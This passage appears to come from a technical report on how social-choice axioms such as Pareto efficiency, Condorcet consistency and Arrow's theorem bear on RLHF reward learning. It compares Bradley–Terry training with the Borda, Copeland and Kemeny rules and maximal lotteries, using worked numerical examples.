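If each person answers two or more comparisons, a method could use the pattern of each person's answers to find a. In that case, Gölz and colleagues' lower bound covers only methods, such as Bradley–Terry training and maximal lotteries, that give a Condorcet loser a probability of at most 1/m. A Condorcet loser is an option that loses to every other option by majority.

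A KL limit makes Bradley–Terry training much worse in the worst case, with a distortion that can grow exponentially in β. Take three options and β = 5:

| Share of people | Utility of a | Utility of b | Utility of c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97.5% | 0.2 | 0 | 1 |
| 2.5% | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 0.195 | 0.025 | 0.975 |

Suppose nearly all the comparisons involve c. Option b beats c 3.1% of the time and a beats c 3.0% of the time, so b gets a slightly higher reward than a. Option a would win 71% of direct comparisons with b, but the dataset contains very few of them. If the base policy almost never produces c, the KL limit keeps the trained policy away from c, so it can only move between a and b. It moves towards b, which is worth about an eighth as much as a on average. These numbers are this report's own, for the paper's construction.

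Nash learning from human feedback keeps the best possible distortion under any KL limit because it uses the majority result on each pair directly. With Bradley–Terry training, the distortion has no upper bound if the developer doesn't draw the two options in each pair independently. Gölz and colleagues point out that this may affect Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard that ranks language models by a Bradley–Terry fit to users' comparisons, because the leaderboard shows new and highly ranked models more often.

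These are worst cases, and real populations may be far from them. Halpern and colleagues cite a 2026 follow-up by Oko and colleagues, subtitled *RLHF Is a Decent Utilitarian Aligner*, so the upper bounds for Bradley–Terry training may not be the best known. The results also depend on comparing people's utilities by giving everyone the same β and utility limits.

### Unanimity is harder to establish from demonstrations

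Even when the developer knows who gave each demonstration, a person's preferences can remain uncertain because many rewards fit that person's demonstrations equally well. The developer knows that the person prefers one trajectory to another only if all of these rewards rank it higher. The developer knows that the preference is unanimous only if this is true for every person.

Suppose everyone travels from the same place and has the same utilities: 4 for a bus that arrives on time, 3 for a taxi, 2 for walking and −2 for a bus that arrives late. The bus is late half the time, so the expected utility of taking it is 1. Everyone agrees on all six pairs of these four trajectories, so Pareto efficiency allows only one ranking.

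A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator reveals that the taxi is worth 1 more than walking and that the bus is worth, on average, 1 less than walking. But S′-redistribution can move reward between the two bus outcomes, so a reward of −2 for an on-time bus and 4 for a late one fits the demonstrations just as well. The developer knows of only one unanimous pair, the taxi over walking, and requiring rankings to respect it leaves 12 of the 24.

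An optimal demonstrator always takes the taxi, which reveals the same single pair. If the bus were on time often enough to be everyone's best choice, an optimal demonstrator would always take the bus. The developer would then not know any unanimous pair of trajectories, and all 24 rankings would remain (own example).

Noisy demonstrations in general either determine the difference between two trajectories' returns exactly or allow it to take any value. They determine it if the trajectories start in the same state and every action with a random result has the same results at the same times in both. Apart from numerical coincidences, any difference in these results leaves the person's preference unknown. In an environment without randomness, noisy demonstrations therefore reveal each person's preferences between all trajectories with the same start state (own derivation). One person whose preference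 is uncertain is enough to remove a unanimous pair here, whereas with known rankings only a person who disagrees can remove one.

### What richer feedback can recover

Asking each person the same question twice would distinguish the first two explanations of the 90% win rate. If everyone prefers a and errs independently one time in ten, 81% choose a twice, 18% give mixed answers and 1% choose b twice. If the population is split 90 to 10 and nobody errs, nobody gives mixed answers. But people may remember their first answer and repeat it. Gölz and colleagues allow for this by making no assumption about how a person's answers are related.

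Even two independent answers from each person don't always show whether a pair is unanimous. Suppose half the people choose a over b 80% of the time and the other half always choose a. Asked twice, 82% choose a both times and 2% choose b both times. The figures are the same if 96.2% of people choose a 92% of the time and the remaining 3.8% choose it 40% of the time (own calculation). Everyone prefers a in the first population but not in the second.

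*Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (Halpern et al., 2026) assumes that each voter has a linear reward whose weights form a vector of length 1, and that voters answer without errors. Under these assumptions, one comparison per voter is enough to find the average vector, and therefore the option with the highest average welfare. Two comparisons of different pairs per voter identify the whole distribution of voters' vectors.

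With two features, the voters' vectors lie on a circle. The win rate for a pair gives the share of voters in one half of the circle, and varying the pair gives the share in every half. Voters spread evenly around the circle and voters split equally between two opposite points both give 50% for almost every pair. If each voter compares two pairs, the data also give the share of voters who lie in one half but not in another, which is the share in an arc. The shares in all arcs determine the distribution (own illustration).

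This doesn't contradict the proof that pooled comparisons can't reveal average utility, because the paper gives every vector length 1, so no voter's preferences are stronger overall than another's. The example from Siththaranjan and colleagues varied how strongly each half of the population felt about b. The paper's result about welfare therefore depends on its assumption about how to compare people. Pareto efficiency doesn't require the second comparison in this model, because voters who make no errors are unanimous exactly when the win rate is 100%.

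Halpern and colleagues report that Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis reached a similar conclusion for people who do make Bradley–Terry errors. One comparison per person isn't enough for egalitarian aims, but two per person identify the distribution of types of people under mild structural conditions. The two-comparison result is the more useful one for the 90% case, because the distribution of types would show whether anyone prefers b. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes the same work as an argument for ternary or other richer feedback.

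A developer could also ask people to pick the best of three responses. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025) studies a model in which each person's utilities are hidden, and Halpern and colleagues summarise its result as essentially complete identification under appropriate structural conditions. The two pairs of people from the earlier example show why a third option helps. Both pairs tie on every pairwise comparison, but when choosing among all three options, nobody in the first pair picks a and nobody in the second picks b.

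Suppose people's utilities for three options follow a joint normal distribution. Pairwise choices then depend on two average utility gaps and the standard deviations of all three gaps. Because the overall scale is arbitrary, this leaves four unknowns, which three win rates can't determine. By my count, best-of-three choices add two more independent rates.

Response times can provide information without extra questions. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) uses the drift-diffusion model, in which a person accumulates evidence until it reaches a boundary and then answers. A stronger preference leads to a faster and more reliable choice. With the boundary and noise set to 1 in the standard formulas, the average answer takes 0.73 units of time if everyone prefers *a* just enough to choose it 90% of the time. If instead 90% of people prefer *a* and 10% prefer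 the alternative, all with a strength of 10, the average is 0.10 units (own calculation).

The paper shows how to recover the population's average preference from anonymous answers and how long each one took, even if the developer doesn't know where the boundary is. But the boundary must be the same for everyone, because otherwise a cautious annotator with a strong preference could look like a hasty one with a weak preference. Reading speed and the length of the responses also affect timing, and standard datasets don't yet record how long annotators take.

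None of these methods can confirm unanimity in a large population from a sample. If 3,000 randomly chosen people all prefer a, up to 0.1% of the population, or 1,000 out of a million users, could still prefer b at the 95% confidence level (own calculation).

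## Can further axioms narrow the set to one reward?

Pareto efficiency and the majority axioms usually allow several rankings, even when a developer knows everyone's preferences. Adding axioms that compare profiles can leave a single method or none.

### When no method remains

The best-known result of the second kind is Arrow's theorem, which Kenneth Arrow published in 1950. It concerns methods that turn a profile into one social ranking, possibly with ties. A reward-learning method that takes rankings as input does this, because its rewards order the options. With three or more options and a finite number of people, no method satisfies all four of these conditions:

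- **Unrestricted domain:** the method returns a ranking for every possible profile.
- **Pareto efficiency:** if everyone prefers a to b, the social ranking puts a above b.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA):** the social order of two options depends only on how each person orders those two.
- **Nondictatorship:** there is no person whose strict preferences the social ranking always follows.

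The proof is short if we replace nondictatorship with the stronger requirements of anonymity and neutrality. With three people, these requirements and IIA together mean that a two-to-one vote must have the same effect on every pair. In Profile 1, a, b and c form a cycle of two-to-one votes, so the social ranking would be a cycle if the majority's choice always ranked higher or always ranked lower. A two-to-one vote must therefore produce a tie. If two people rank a ≻ b ≻ c and the third ranks c ≻ a ≻ b, then c ties with both a and b, so a and b must tie with each other, but everyone prefers a to b (own derivation).

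Without nondictatorship, the only methods that satisfy the other conditions copy one fixed person's ranking. In Profile 2, IIA therefore reduces the six Pareto-efficient rankings to three, one for each person, and nondictatorship removes those as well (own derivation). A developer who needs a reward only for this profile can still use any of the six, because the theorem rules out only a procedure that satisfies the conditions whatever the annotators say.

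Maskin (2024), in *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition*, notes that very few voting methods satisfy IIA, while nearly all satisfy the other three conditions. IIA is usually justified on the grounds that it prevents spoilers, candidates who change the winner by splitting another candidate's votes. But it also prevents a method from using evidence about how strongly people feel. Suppose 45% of people rank x ≻ z ≻ y and 55% rank y ≻ x ≻ z. The Borda count gives an option one point for each option a person ranks below it. With these rankings, x comes first. If the 45% move z to last place, y comes first, although nobody has changed how they rank x against y.

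Maskin defends this change by arguing that, if we know nothing that distinguishes the options in advance, the expected gap between x and y is larger when someone ranks z between them. He therefore weakens IIA so that the social order of two options can also depend on how many options each person ranks between them. The Borda count is the only rule that satisfies this weaker axiom together with anonymity, neutrality, continuity and a few other mild conditions.

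*Axioms for Defeat in Democratic Elections* (Holliday, 2020) weakens IIA differently, to a condition called Coherent IIA. Combined with five other axioms, this condition leads to a different method, Split Cycle, which settles majority cycles by discarding their weakest majorities. So someone who accepts that IIA is too strong still has to decide which part of it to keep.

### Three lists that leave one rule

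Peyton Young proved in 1974 that the Borda count is the only method of choosing winners that satisfies neutrality and three other axioms:

- **Faithfulness:** if there is only one person, that person's favourite wins.
- **Consistency:** if two separate groups have any winners in common, the combined group chooses exactly those winners.
- **Cancellation:** if every pair of options is tied, all the options win.

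Cancellation and consistency together imply that the winners depend only on the majority margins. Suppose profiles P and Q have the same margin on every pair, and let Q′ be Q with everyone's ranking reversed. Every pair is then tied in both Q + Q′ and P + Q′, so adding Q + Q′ to P leaves P's winners unchanged, and adding P + Q′ to Q leaves Q's winners unchanged. Both additions produce P + Q + Q′, so P and Q have the same winners (own derivation).

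Young's theorem is about choosing winners, but a reward function ranks every option. Nitzan and Rubinstein (1981), in *A further characterization of Borda ranking method*, prove a version of the theorem for whole rankings, replacing faithfulness with monotonicity. They also allow a person's comparisons to form a cycle, which is useful because annotators sometimes contradict themselves.

Kemeny's rule chooses the ranking with the fewest disagreements, counting one for each pair that each person orders differently. Young and Levenglick show in *A Consistent Extension of Condorcet's Election Principle* (1977, final version 1978) that neutrality, consistency and a Condorcet condition essentially determine this rule. The Condorcet condition says that if most people prefer a to b, the chosen ranking never places b immediately above a. If a and b are tied, swapping them when they are adjacent must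 give an equally good ranking. Consistency says that if two groups separately arrive at the same full ranking, the combined group must keep it. It imposes no constraint when the groups agree only on the winner.

The third list uses methods that return a lottery over options. In 2015, Brandl, Brandt and Seedig, in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice*, proved that two main axioms leave only the maximal lotteries discussed earlier:

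- **Population-consistency:** if two groups both choose a lottery, the combined group chooses it too.
- **Composition-consistency:** if everyone ranks some options next to one another, these options count as variants. Adding variants must not change the probability of any other option. The variants share their total probability in the same proportions as if they were the only options.

The theorem needs both axioms. Choosing a random person's favourite satisfies the first but violates the second, and replacing every majority margin with its cube before computing the lottery does the reverse. The theorem also needs some background conditions, which *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited* (Brandl and Brandt, 2026) restates for a finite number of voters. One is that the universe of possible options is infinite. If it is finite and contains at least five options, other methods also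 satisfy the axioms, although the lotteries they choose are still approximately maximal.

### The lists disagree

Suppose three people rank a ≻ b ≻ c and two rank b ≻ c ≻ a. Option a gets two Borda points from each of the first three people, for a total of 6. Option b gets one point from each of them and two from each of the others, for a total of 7, and option c gets 2. The Borda ranking is therefore b ≻ a ≻ c. But option a beats both b and c by three votes to two, so it is the Condorcet winner. Kemeny's rule gives a ≻ b ≻ c, and the maximal lottery assigns probability one to a.

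The only unanimous pair is b over c, and both rankings respect it, so Pareto efficiency can't settle the dispute.

Supporters of Borda winners and supporters of Condorcet winners can each point to a flaw in the other's choice. Removing c, which everyone considers worse than b, changes the Borda winner from b to a. The Condorcet winner can change when people whose preferences are perfectly balanced are added. Suppose six more people join, two with each of the rankings a ≻ c ≻ b, c ≻ b ≻ a and b ≻ a ≻ c. An anonymous and neutral method must treat a, b and c as tied among these six. Yet in the combined group of 11, b beats a by six to five and c by seven to four, so b replaces a as the Condorcet winner.

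| Method | Original five people | With the balanced six | Profile 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borda | b ≻ a ≻ c | b ≻ a ≻ c | a, b and c tied above d |
| Kemeny | a ≻ b ≻ c | b ≻ a ≻ c | three rankings tied |
| Maximal lottery | a | b | a, b and c, one third each |

(Own calculation.)

For winners, the change from a to b violates consistency, since a is the only winner among the five people and one of the tied winners among the six. Young and Levenglick prove that every method that always elects Condorcet winners violates consistency in this sense. Kemeny's rule and maximal lotteries can satisfy it because they output rankings and lotteries, and consistency applies only when the two groups share an output. Here they share none, because the five people's ranking, a ≻ b ≻ c, is not among the six people's best Kemeny rankings, and the six people's maximal lottery is an even split, which differs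 from the five people's (own derivation). All three lists contain a consistency axiom, but what it requires depends on whether the output is a winner, a ranking or a lottery.

The last column of the table also shows that one rule doesn't always mean one ranking. In Profile 1, Kemeny's rule leaves three.

How far the set narrows therefore depends on the choice of axioms, which a developer has to defend in terms of the task. Brandl and colleagues motivate their two axioms as protection against a planner who divides the voters strategically or adds variants of an option. Both concerns apply to reward learning, where developers collect labels in batches and sample the options from a model. Brandl and colleagues also argue that lotteries are more acceptable for frequent, minor decisions than for a presidential election. A lottery suits a language model, which already samples its responses, but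 a maximal lottery does not rank the options to which it gives zero probability.

Developers often make this choice without discussing axioms. Ordinary Bradley–Terry training follows Borda's rule in the idealised setting. If the developer first replaces each pair's labels with the majority's choice, training follows Copeland's rule instead, as Halpern and colleagues point out. In the five-person example, this step moves *a* from second place to first. A team that adopted it only to remove noise from the labels would also have chosen Condorcet over Borda.

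### Axioms for learning from comparisons

Classical axioms assume complete rankings, but a reward model usually learns from a pool of separate comparisons. *Axioms for Learning from Pairwise Comparisons* (Noothigattu, Peters and Procaccia, 2020) adapts four axioms to such data. It studies models that give each option its own reward, where the probability of choosing one option over another increases with the difference between their rewards.

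Their version of Pareto efficiency requires the reward of a to be at least that of b when a beats b more often than b beats a, and when a wins more often and loses less often than b against every other option. Maximum-likelihood training satisfies this axiom because, if the fit placed a below b, swapping their rewards would make the data more probable. The result depends on each option having its own reward. With shared parameters, a developer may be unable to swap two rewards without changing others.

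Monotonicity requires that adding a comparison that a wins against b never lowers a's reward relative to any other option, and never raises b's reward relative to any other option. Training satisfies this too, under mild conditions on the noise curve. Unlike the axioms about rankings, monotonicity constrains differences between rewards, but it doesn't fix their scale, since a method that multiplied all its rewards by ten would also satisfy it (own inference). It also allows new comparisons to change the order of options they don't involve. In one of the paper's simulations, adding comparisons between b and c swaps the order of a and d.

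Bradley–Terry training fails the other two axioms. For pairwise majority consistency, suppose a beats b by 3 to 2, a beats c by 3 to 2, and b beats c by 10 to 1. The rewards are 0 for a, 0.316 for b and −1.256 for c. The large win over c raises b's reward, so b comes first even though a beats both b and c. The same failure occurs in the five-person profile, where b beats c unanimously, so it does not depend on unequal numbers of comparisons. Noothigattu and colleagues sampled datasets with three options and a clear majority ranking, and Bradley–Terry training violated the axiom in 16.6% of them.

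Separability requires that if a ranks above c in each of two datasets, a also ranks above c when the datasets are merged. In the paper's counterexample, a beats c by 6 to 4 in both datasets. In the first, c also beats b by 100 to 1, and in the second, b also beats a by 100 to 1. The fit to each dataset alone ranks a above c. In the merged data, the large margins for c over b and b over a outweigh a's small margin over c, so the fit ranks c above a.

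Whether separability fails depends on how the developer collects the data. A developer using Bradley–Terry can ensure separability by comparing all pairs equally often in each dataset, because the rewards then rank options by their total wins, and these totals add up when datasets merge (own derivation). The paper reports failures in about 1.5% of such cases with three options, but this is for the Thurstone–Mosteller model, which assumes normally distributed errors.

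For linear rewards, Hollender and Kraiczy extend Pareto efficiency from observed pairs to all directions in feature space. If everyone favours a common direction, the earlier result about the Pareto cone implies that only non-negative combinations of people's parameter vectors satisfy the axiom. The rewards it excludes therefore depend on the chosen features.

### Near-duplicate responses

A language model often writes the same answer in several ways. Suppose a developer trains on a, b and c from Profile 1, leaving out d and comparing all pairs equally often. As before, all three get the same reward. If the developer adds c′, a paraphrase of c that everyone likes exactly as much as c, then b beats both c and c′, while a loses to both. Bradley–Terry training now puts b first and a last, with a reward gap of about 0.34 between them. If the base policy gives a and b equal probability and β =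 10, the trained model produces b about 29 times as often as a. Paraphrasing a instead would put c first, and paraphrasing b would put a first (own calculation).

In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) propose robustness to approximate clones, the axiom about reward values introduced earlier. For any tolerance δ, there must be a distance ε such that when a response is added within ε of an existing one, the two responses' rewards are within δ of each other and every existing reward changes by at most δ. The axiom applies when the data contain the true win rates, so that sampling error isn't mistaken for sensitivity to clones. It excludes standard Bradley–Terry training with a penalty on large rewards.

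Their remedy gives each response a weight w(x), the share of the whole response space that lies closer to x than to any other response in the data. Training then minimises

−Σ w(x)w(y) p(x ≻ y) log σ(r(x) − r(y)) + (λ/2) Σ w(x)r(x)²,

where p(x ≻ y) is the observed win rate, σ is the logistic function and λ sets the penalty on large rewards. Suppose the possible responses fill a square and the data contain three of its corners, (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1). Their weights are 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a near-copy of the last at (0.9, 1) leaves the first two weights at 0.34 and 0.24, while the near-copy takes most of the third corner's weight. The pair's combined weight is 0.42, close to the original 0.375. If a, b and c start with equal weights in the paraphrase example, c and c′ share one third between them and all the rewards stay equal (own calculation).

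Procaccia and colleagues prove that this method is robust to approximate clones if each person's reward changes gradually with distance. They also tested it on descriptions of Paris, using GPT-4o-mini to write the descriptions and to simulate three types of annotator with different tastes for food, art and romance. Under standard training, adding near-duplicates changed the highest-rated topic from romance to art, but the weighted method's average rewards barely changed. The test used one prompt and simulated annotators, and they say it is not evidence of how often clones cause problems in practice.

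The guarantee depends on the distance measure. For example, two medical answers that differ only by the word "not" may be close together in an embedding, although people would value them very differently (own example). The assumption that rewards change gradually would then fail.

It also depends on what counts as the whole response space, which can decide the winner. Suppose a, b and c from Profile 1 are 400, 500 and 600 words long, and distance is the difference in length. If possible responses range from 400 to 600 words, the weights are 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, and a comes first. If they range from 400 to 1,000 words, c has three quarters of the weight and b comes first. If they range from 0 to 600, a has three quarters of the weight and c comes first (own calculation). The weighted method stops the number of paraphrases from deciding the order, but the developer has to choose a range. Procaccia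 and colleagues acknowledge that other weighting schemes could work.

Voting theorists define clones differently, as alternatives that every voter ranks next to each other. In the five-person profile, b and c fit this definition, so they count as variants under composition-consistency, and adding c cannot stop a from winning. But they are not near-duplicates in the sense of Procaccia and colleagues, because everyone prefers b to c. Even if b and c each get half of a's weight, the weighted method still puts b first (own calculation).

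Maximal lotteries have the opposite weakness. Halpern and colleagues note that they ignore exact duplicates but can respond to approximate ones, however close. In an example constructed for this report, if a is the Condorcet winner and 50.1% of people prefer a slightly reworded version of it, all the probability can move to the new version. That is harmless if the wording doesn't matter, but it violates the requirement to treat near-duplicates nearly equally.

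### What would determine the numbers?

Even if the axioms leave only one ranking, every reward function that preserves that ranking still satisfies them. To determine the reward values, a theorem would need both axioms about those values and data that contain information about the size of the differences between them.

One candidate axiom is additivity, which requires each option's score in a combined group to be the sum of its scores in the separate groups. If we also require anonymity, neutrality, faithfulness and a version of cancellation that makes all scores equal when every pair is tied, then by Young's theorem the scores must be Borda points, up to a positive scale factor and a constant shared by all options (own derivation). In the five-person profile, a gets 6 points, b gets 7 and c gets 2. But if we duplicate all five people, the points double, and training a policy on them has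 the same effect as doubling β. Averaging the points over people avoids this and satisfies the homogeneity condition that Brandl and Brandt use, under which copying the whole electorate changes nothing. The scale factor remains free, and nothing in the rankings could determine it.

Win rates offer another route. Procaccia and colleagues prove that standard training with a penalty returns the only rewards for which every option x satisfies

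observed average win rate of x = predicted average win rate of x + λr(x).

As λ approaches zero, this becomes a calibration axiom: the reward must correctly predict each option's average win rate. For the five-person profile, with all pairs compared equally often, the axiom puts b's reward about 0.31 above a's, and a's about 1.24 above c's (own calculation). It determines the scale of the reward as well as the order, up to an added constant, even when no reward can match the win rate of every pair.

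The learned rewards depend on the assumed noise curve. In the example from Noothigattu and colleagues where b beats c by 10 to 1, the Thurstone–Mosteller rewards for a, b and c are 0, 0.217 and −0.751. The gap between b and a is 29% of the gap between a and c, compared with 25% under Bradley–Terry (own arithmetic), so rescaling can't make the two sets of rewards agree. Justifying the Bradley–Terry rewards with axioms would also require justifying the logistic curve.

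Pooled comparisons don't determine average utility, so they can't tell us which rewards would satisfy an axiom requiring rewards to equal it. Procaccia and colleagues show that even with two people, two options and unlimited data, every method can be wrong by an arbitrarily large amount for some pair of utility functions, after allowing for a constant difference between the rewards and average utility.

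## Which of the remaining rewards does training select, and does the choice matter?

Many reward functions usually satisfy the axioms, but a training run returns only one. The result depends on how the developer prepares the labels, what form the reward function can take, and which comparisons the dataset contains.

### Why Bradley–Terry training follows the Borda count

Suppose a developer knows P(y ≻ z), the share of people who prefer response y to response z, for every pair of responses to a prompt. Each response can have its own reward, and both responses in a comparison come from the same distribution D. Without a penalty on large rewards, the best fit then satisfies the calibration condition from the previous section, which Halpern and colleagues derive by setting the derivative of the loss with respect to each reward to zero:

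average over z of P(y ≻ z) = average over z of σ(r(y) − r(z)),

where z is a random response from D and σ is the logistic function. The left side is the chance that y beats a random response, which is its Borda score. The right side depends on y only through r(y), and it rises when r(y) rises. A response with a higher Borda score must therefore have a higher reward. Halpern and colleagues trace the identity back to Ernst Zermelo, who published it in 1929, and note that several people later rediscovered it.

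The Borda score depends on D, so the ranking can change even when nobody's preferences do. In the five-person profile from the previous section, three people rank a ≻ b ≻ c and two rank b ≻ c ≻ a. Suppose the model writes a and b equally often. If c, which everyone ranks below b, makes up more than a fifth of the model's responses, b gets the highest reward. If c makes up less than a fifth, a does (own calculation).

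The Borda count favours responses that do reasonably well against all the others. In this profile, two people rank a last and nobody ranks b last. Halpern and colleagues mention the usual criticism that such a rule can rank bland responses above distinctive ones that some people love and others dislike.

### What happens when majority votes replace individual labels

If the developer replaces the labels on each pair with the majority's choice, every P(y ≻ z) becomes 1 or 0. The left side of the condition then measures how many majority contests y wins, so training ranks responses by their number of wins, which is Copeland's rule. Xiao and colleagues call this Copeland RLHF and prove that it satisfies Pareto efficiency, Condorcet consistency and pairwise majority consistency if everyone ranks all the responses and each response can have its own reward.

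The derivation assumes that a finite best fit exists, but with majority labels there often isn't one. A Condorcet winner wins all its contests, so the fit keeps improving as its reward rises. A developer can solve this by adding a penalty of (λ/2)r(y)² for each response. The penalty adds a term to the right side that also rises with r(y), so the order is still Copeland's (own derivation), but the penalty determines the gaps between the rewards.

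In the five-person profile, the majority prefers a to b, a to c and b to c. With one majority label per pair, the fitted rewards of a, b and c are equally spaced, with gaps of 1.76 if λ is 0.1 and 5.25 if λ is 0.001. The table shows the KL-regularised policies when β = 1 and the base policy gives the three options equal probability (own calculation).

| Labels | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual, no penalty | 38% | 51% | 11% |
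| Majority, λ = 0.1 | 83% | 14% | 2.5% |
| Majority, λ = 0.001 | 99.5% | 0.5% | under 0.01% |

All three rewards satisfy Pareto efficiency. The last two induce the same ranking and differ only because of λ. The size of each majority affects the gaps when training uses individual labels, but not when it uses majority labels, where a vote of 501 to 499 has the same effect as one of 999 to 1.

### One label per comparison

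Xiao and colleagues ask why RLHF works well in practice if it violates the majority axioms. They answer that developers usually pay for only one label per comparison. They assume that exactly one person labels each pair of responses, though different people can label different pairs and the labels may contain cycles. Every win rate is then 0 or 1, so ordinary training already follows Copeland's rule and satisfies Condorcet consistency and pairwise majority consistency.

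This guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because only one person labels each pair and training follows that label even if most people disagree with it. Suppose there are four responses, 60% of people share the majority preference on each of the six pairs, and a different random person labels each pair. All six labels then match the majority's preferences only 4.7% of the time. Even if 90% of people agree on each pair, all six match only 53% of the time (own calculation).

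Xiao and colleagues quote OpenAI researchers who instead asked each labeler to rank between four and nine responses to a prompt. If only one person ranks the responses to a given prompt, the labels are that person's ranking, and an unrestricted reward reproduces it. The reward then respects every unanimous preference, because the labeler shares it, but it doesn't reflect anyone else's preferences on that prompt (own derivation).

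A real reward model uses the same parameters for all prompts, so it combines the judgments of people who labelled similar prompts. If two prompts are nearly identical and their labellers disagree, the model's rewards will be a compromise, much as they would be with several labels on one pair. This pushes the fit back towards win rates and the Borda count (own inference). A reward model needs this pooling to handle new prompts, so having only one label per pair can explain at most part of RLHF's success.

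Xiao and colleagues also propose axioms about the probabilities a model gives its responses. If 60% of people prefer one of two responses, their preference-matching axiom requires the model to produce it 60% of the time. With more than two responses, the axiom applies only when a single distribution can match every win rate, which they prove happens exactly when a Bradley–Terry reward r fits the data. Ordinary training then satisfies the axiom if each response's probability is proportional to exp(r).

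Preference matching determines the size of the reward gaps, while the ranking axioms don't. It also conflicts with using majority labels. If people split 60–40 between two responses, the majority label is the same as if everyone agreed, so the fitted gap can't reflect the split (own derivation). A developer who uses individual labels can still fail to match preferences by choosing a different β. With a uniform base policy and β = 10, the majority's response appears 98.3% of the time instead of 60% (own arithmetic).

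### How a linear reward can reverse a unanimous preference

Unrestricted Bradley–Terry training satisfies Pareto efficiency because the Borda count does. With linear rewards, the Borda ranking may not be feasible, and the best-fitting reward can fall outside the admissible set even when that set isn't empty. Ge and colleagues prove this with six options. The example below uses their construction with numbers chosen for this report.

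Two of the three annotators rank a ≻ a′ ≻ b ≻ b′ ≻ c′ ≻ c, and the third ranks c′ ≻ c ≻ b′ ≻ b ≻ a′ ≻ a. All three prefer c′ to c, but they disagree about every other pair.

| Option | Features | First two annotators, θ = (1, 3) | Third annotator, θ = (−1, 0) | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | (2, 1) | 5 | −2 | 0.93 |
| a′ | (1.9, 1) | 4.9 | −1.9 | 0.89 |
| b | (1, 1) | 4 | −1 | 0.51 |
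| b′ | (0.9, 1) | 3.9 | −0.9 | 0.47 |
| c′ | (−0.1, 0.05) | 0.05 | 0.1 | −0.04 |
| c | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

(Own calculation.)

The fitted parameters are about (0.42, 0.09), which put c above c′. Two thirds of the annotators rank a, b and c in that order and the rest rank them in reverse, so the best fit to these three alone spaces their rewards equally. Moving from b to a changes the features by (1, 0), and moving from c to b changes them by (1, 1). Both moves can add the same reward only if the second feature has a weight of zero. The copies a′, b′ and c′ are so close to the originals that including them hardly changes this. But the first two annotators prefer c′ to c only because of the second feature.

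In general, the construction places a′ and b′ at a distance ε to the left of the originals and c′ at (−ε, δε), where δ is between 0 and 1. Any parameter vector (1, k) with k above 1/δ produces the first group's ranking. The paper incorrectly uses (1, 1), which gives c′ a reward of −(1 − δ)ε, below c's reward of zero. The theorem still holds with a corrected vector, and Nasipuri and colleagues also note that the proof contains an incorrect parameter that can be corrected. The theorem covers many other convex losses, including the hinge loss.

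The majority's ranking is feasible here because (1, 3) produces it, so the fitted reward also violates pairwise majority consistency. The gap between c and c′ is only 0.04, but a high β magnifies it. With β = 50 and equal base probabilities, the trained model produces c more than six times as often as c′ (own calculation).

The error can be much larger for new responses, which the reward model can score even if no annotator has compared them. Suppose response A differs from response B by (−10, 5). All three annotators prefer A, the first two by 5 units of reward and the third by 10, but the fitted reward for A is 3.8 lower than for B (own calculation).

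Hollender and Kraiczy explain these failures with the idea of a budget. When annotators disagree about a pair, training penalizes a large reward gap in either direction, which limits the size of θ. Within that limit, comparisons between very different responses and comparisons in directions that occur often have the most influence on where θ points. A unanimous preference between two similar responses has little influence.

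They also show that directly limiting the size of θ can cause a violation with only one annotator, so this kind of failure doesn't require disagreement between people. Suppose the annotator's parameters are (0.5, 1) and the options are a at (1, 0), b at (0, 0) and c at (−0.1, 0.1), so the annotator ranks a ≻ c ≻ b. If θ must have length 1, the best fit is about (0.998, 0.06), which puts b above c (own calculation, for their construction). Developers often limit the size of parameters to prevent overfitting.

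### A rule that stays inside the admissible set

Ge and colleagues prove that training a linear reward on majority labels satisfies pairwise majority consistency. If some θ agrees with every majority, multiplying it by a large enough number brings the loss as close to its minimum as desired, while a θ that reverses even one majority always has a higher loss. But this method uses only the winner of each pairwise vote, and they also prove that such methods must sometimes violate Pareto efficiency. Xiao and colleagues' stronger result for majority labels therefore doesn't hold for linear rewards.

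Ge and colleagues instead propose leximax Copeland subject to Pareto, which fills the ranking from the top. First place goes to the option with the most majority wins among those that some θ can rank first while respecting all unanimous pairs. The rule fills each later place in the same way, keeping the earlier choices fixed. A linear program can check at each step whether a suitable θ exists, and ranking m options takes at most about m² checks.

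In their seven-option example from earlier, no θ can rank the compromise at (1/4, 1/4, 1/4) first. If the three voters have weights (1, 0.2, 0.1), (0.1, 1, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.1, 1), the compromise wins all six of its contests and each voter's favourite wins four. Since the compromise can't come first, the rule ranks one of the favourites first, breaking the tie arbitrarily, and the compromise second (own calculation).

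The rule satisfies Pareto efficiency and pairwise majority consistency. Ge and colleagues also prove that it ranks an option first if most voters do, and that raising the winner in someone's ranking never makes it lose. The rule's only inputs are which pairs are unanimous and which option wins each majority vote, so a developer could estimate them from a sample instead of collecting complete rankings.

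However, it violates separability, a condition about combining groups of voters. A linear version of Kemeny's rule, which chooses the feasible ranking with the fewest disagreements, satisfies separability but violates Pareto efficiency. Adding Pareto efficiency as a constraint makes this rule violate separability.

Leximax Copeland also returns only a ranking. In the six-option example, the reward vectors (1, 3) and (1, 30) both produce the ranking it selects. But a new response at (−10, 1) scores −7 under the first vector and 20 under the second, while c scores zero under both (own arithmetic). The axioms on the six ranked options therefore don't determine whether the new response is better than c.

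### More flexible rewards

Hollender and Kraiczy prove that the problem remains even if the reward can be a polynomial of any fixed degree instead of only a weighted sum. Their construction has two features, x and y. Two of three voters care only about x, and the third cares only about y. One option lies at (0, 0) and another very close to it at (δ, δ), so all three voters prefer the second. The voters disagree about every other pair.

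The remaining options lie on parallel lines along which y falls by two whenever x rises by one. On each line, the options that the majority likes for their high x also have much lower y, and the fitted reward wrongly attributes the preference to low y. The quantity −x − y rises with x along each line, and the options are placed so that it matches the best possible rewards exactly. No other polynomial of the permitted degree does so. The fitted reward is therefore close to −x − y, which falls when both features rise, so it ranks the option at (δ, δ) below the one at (0, 0).

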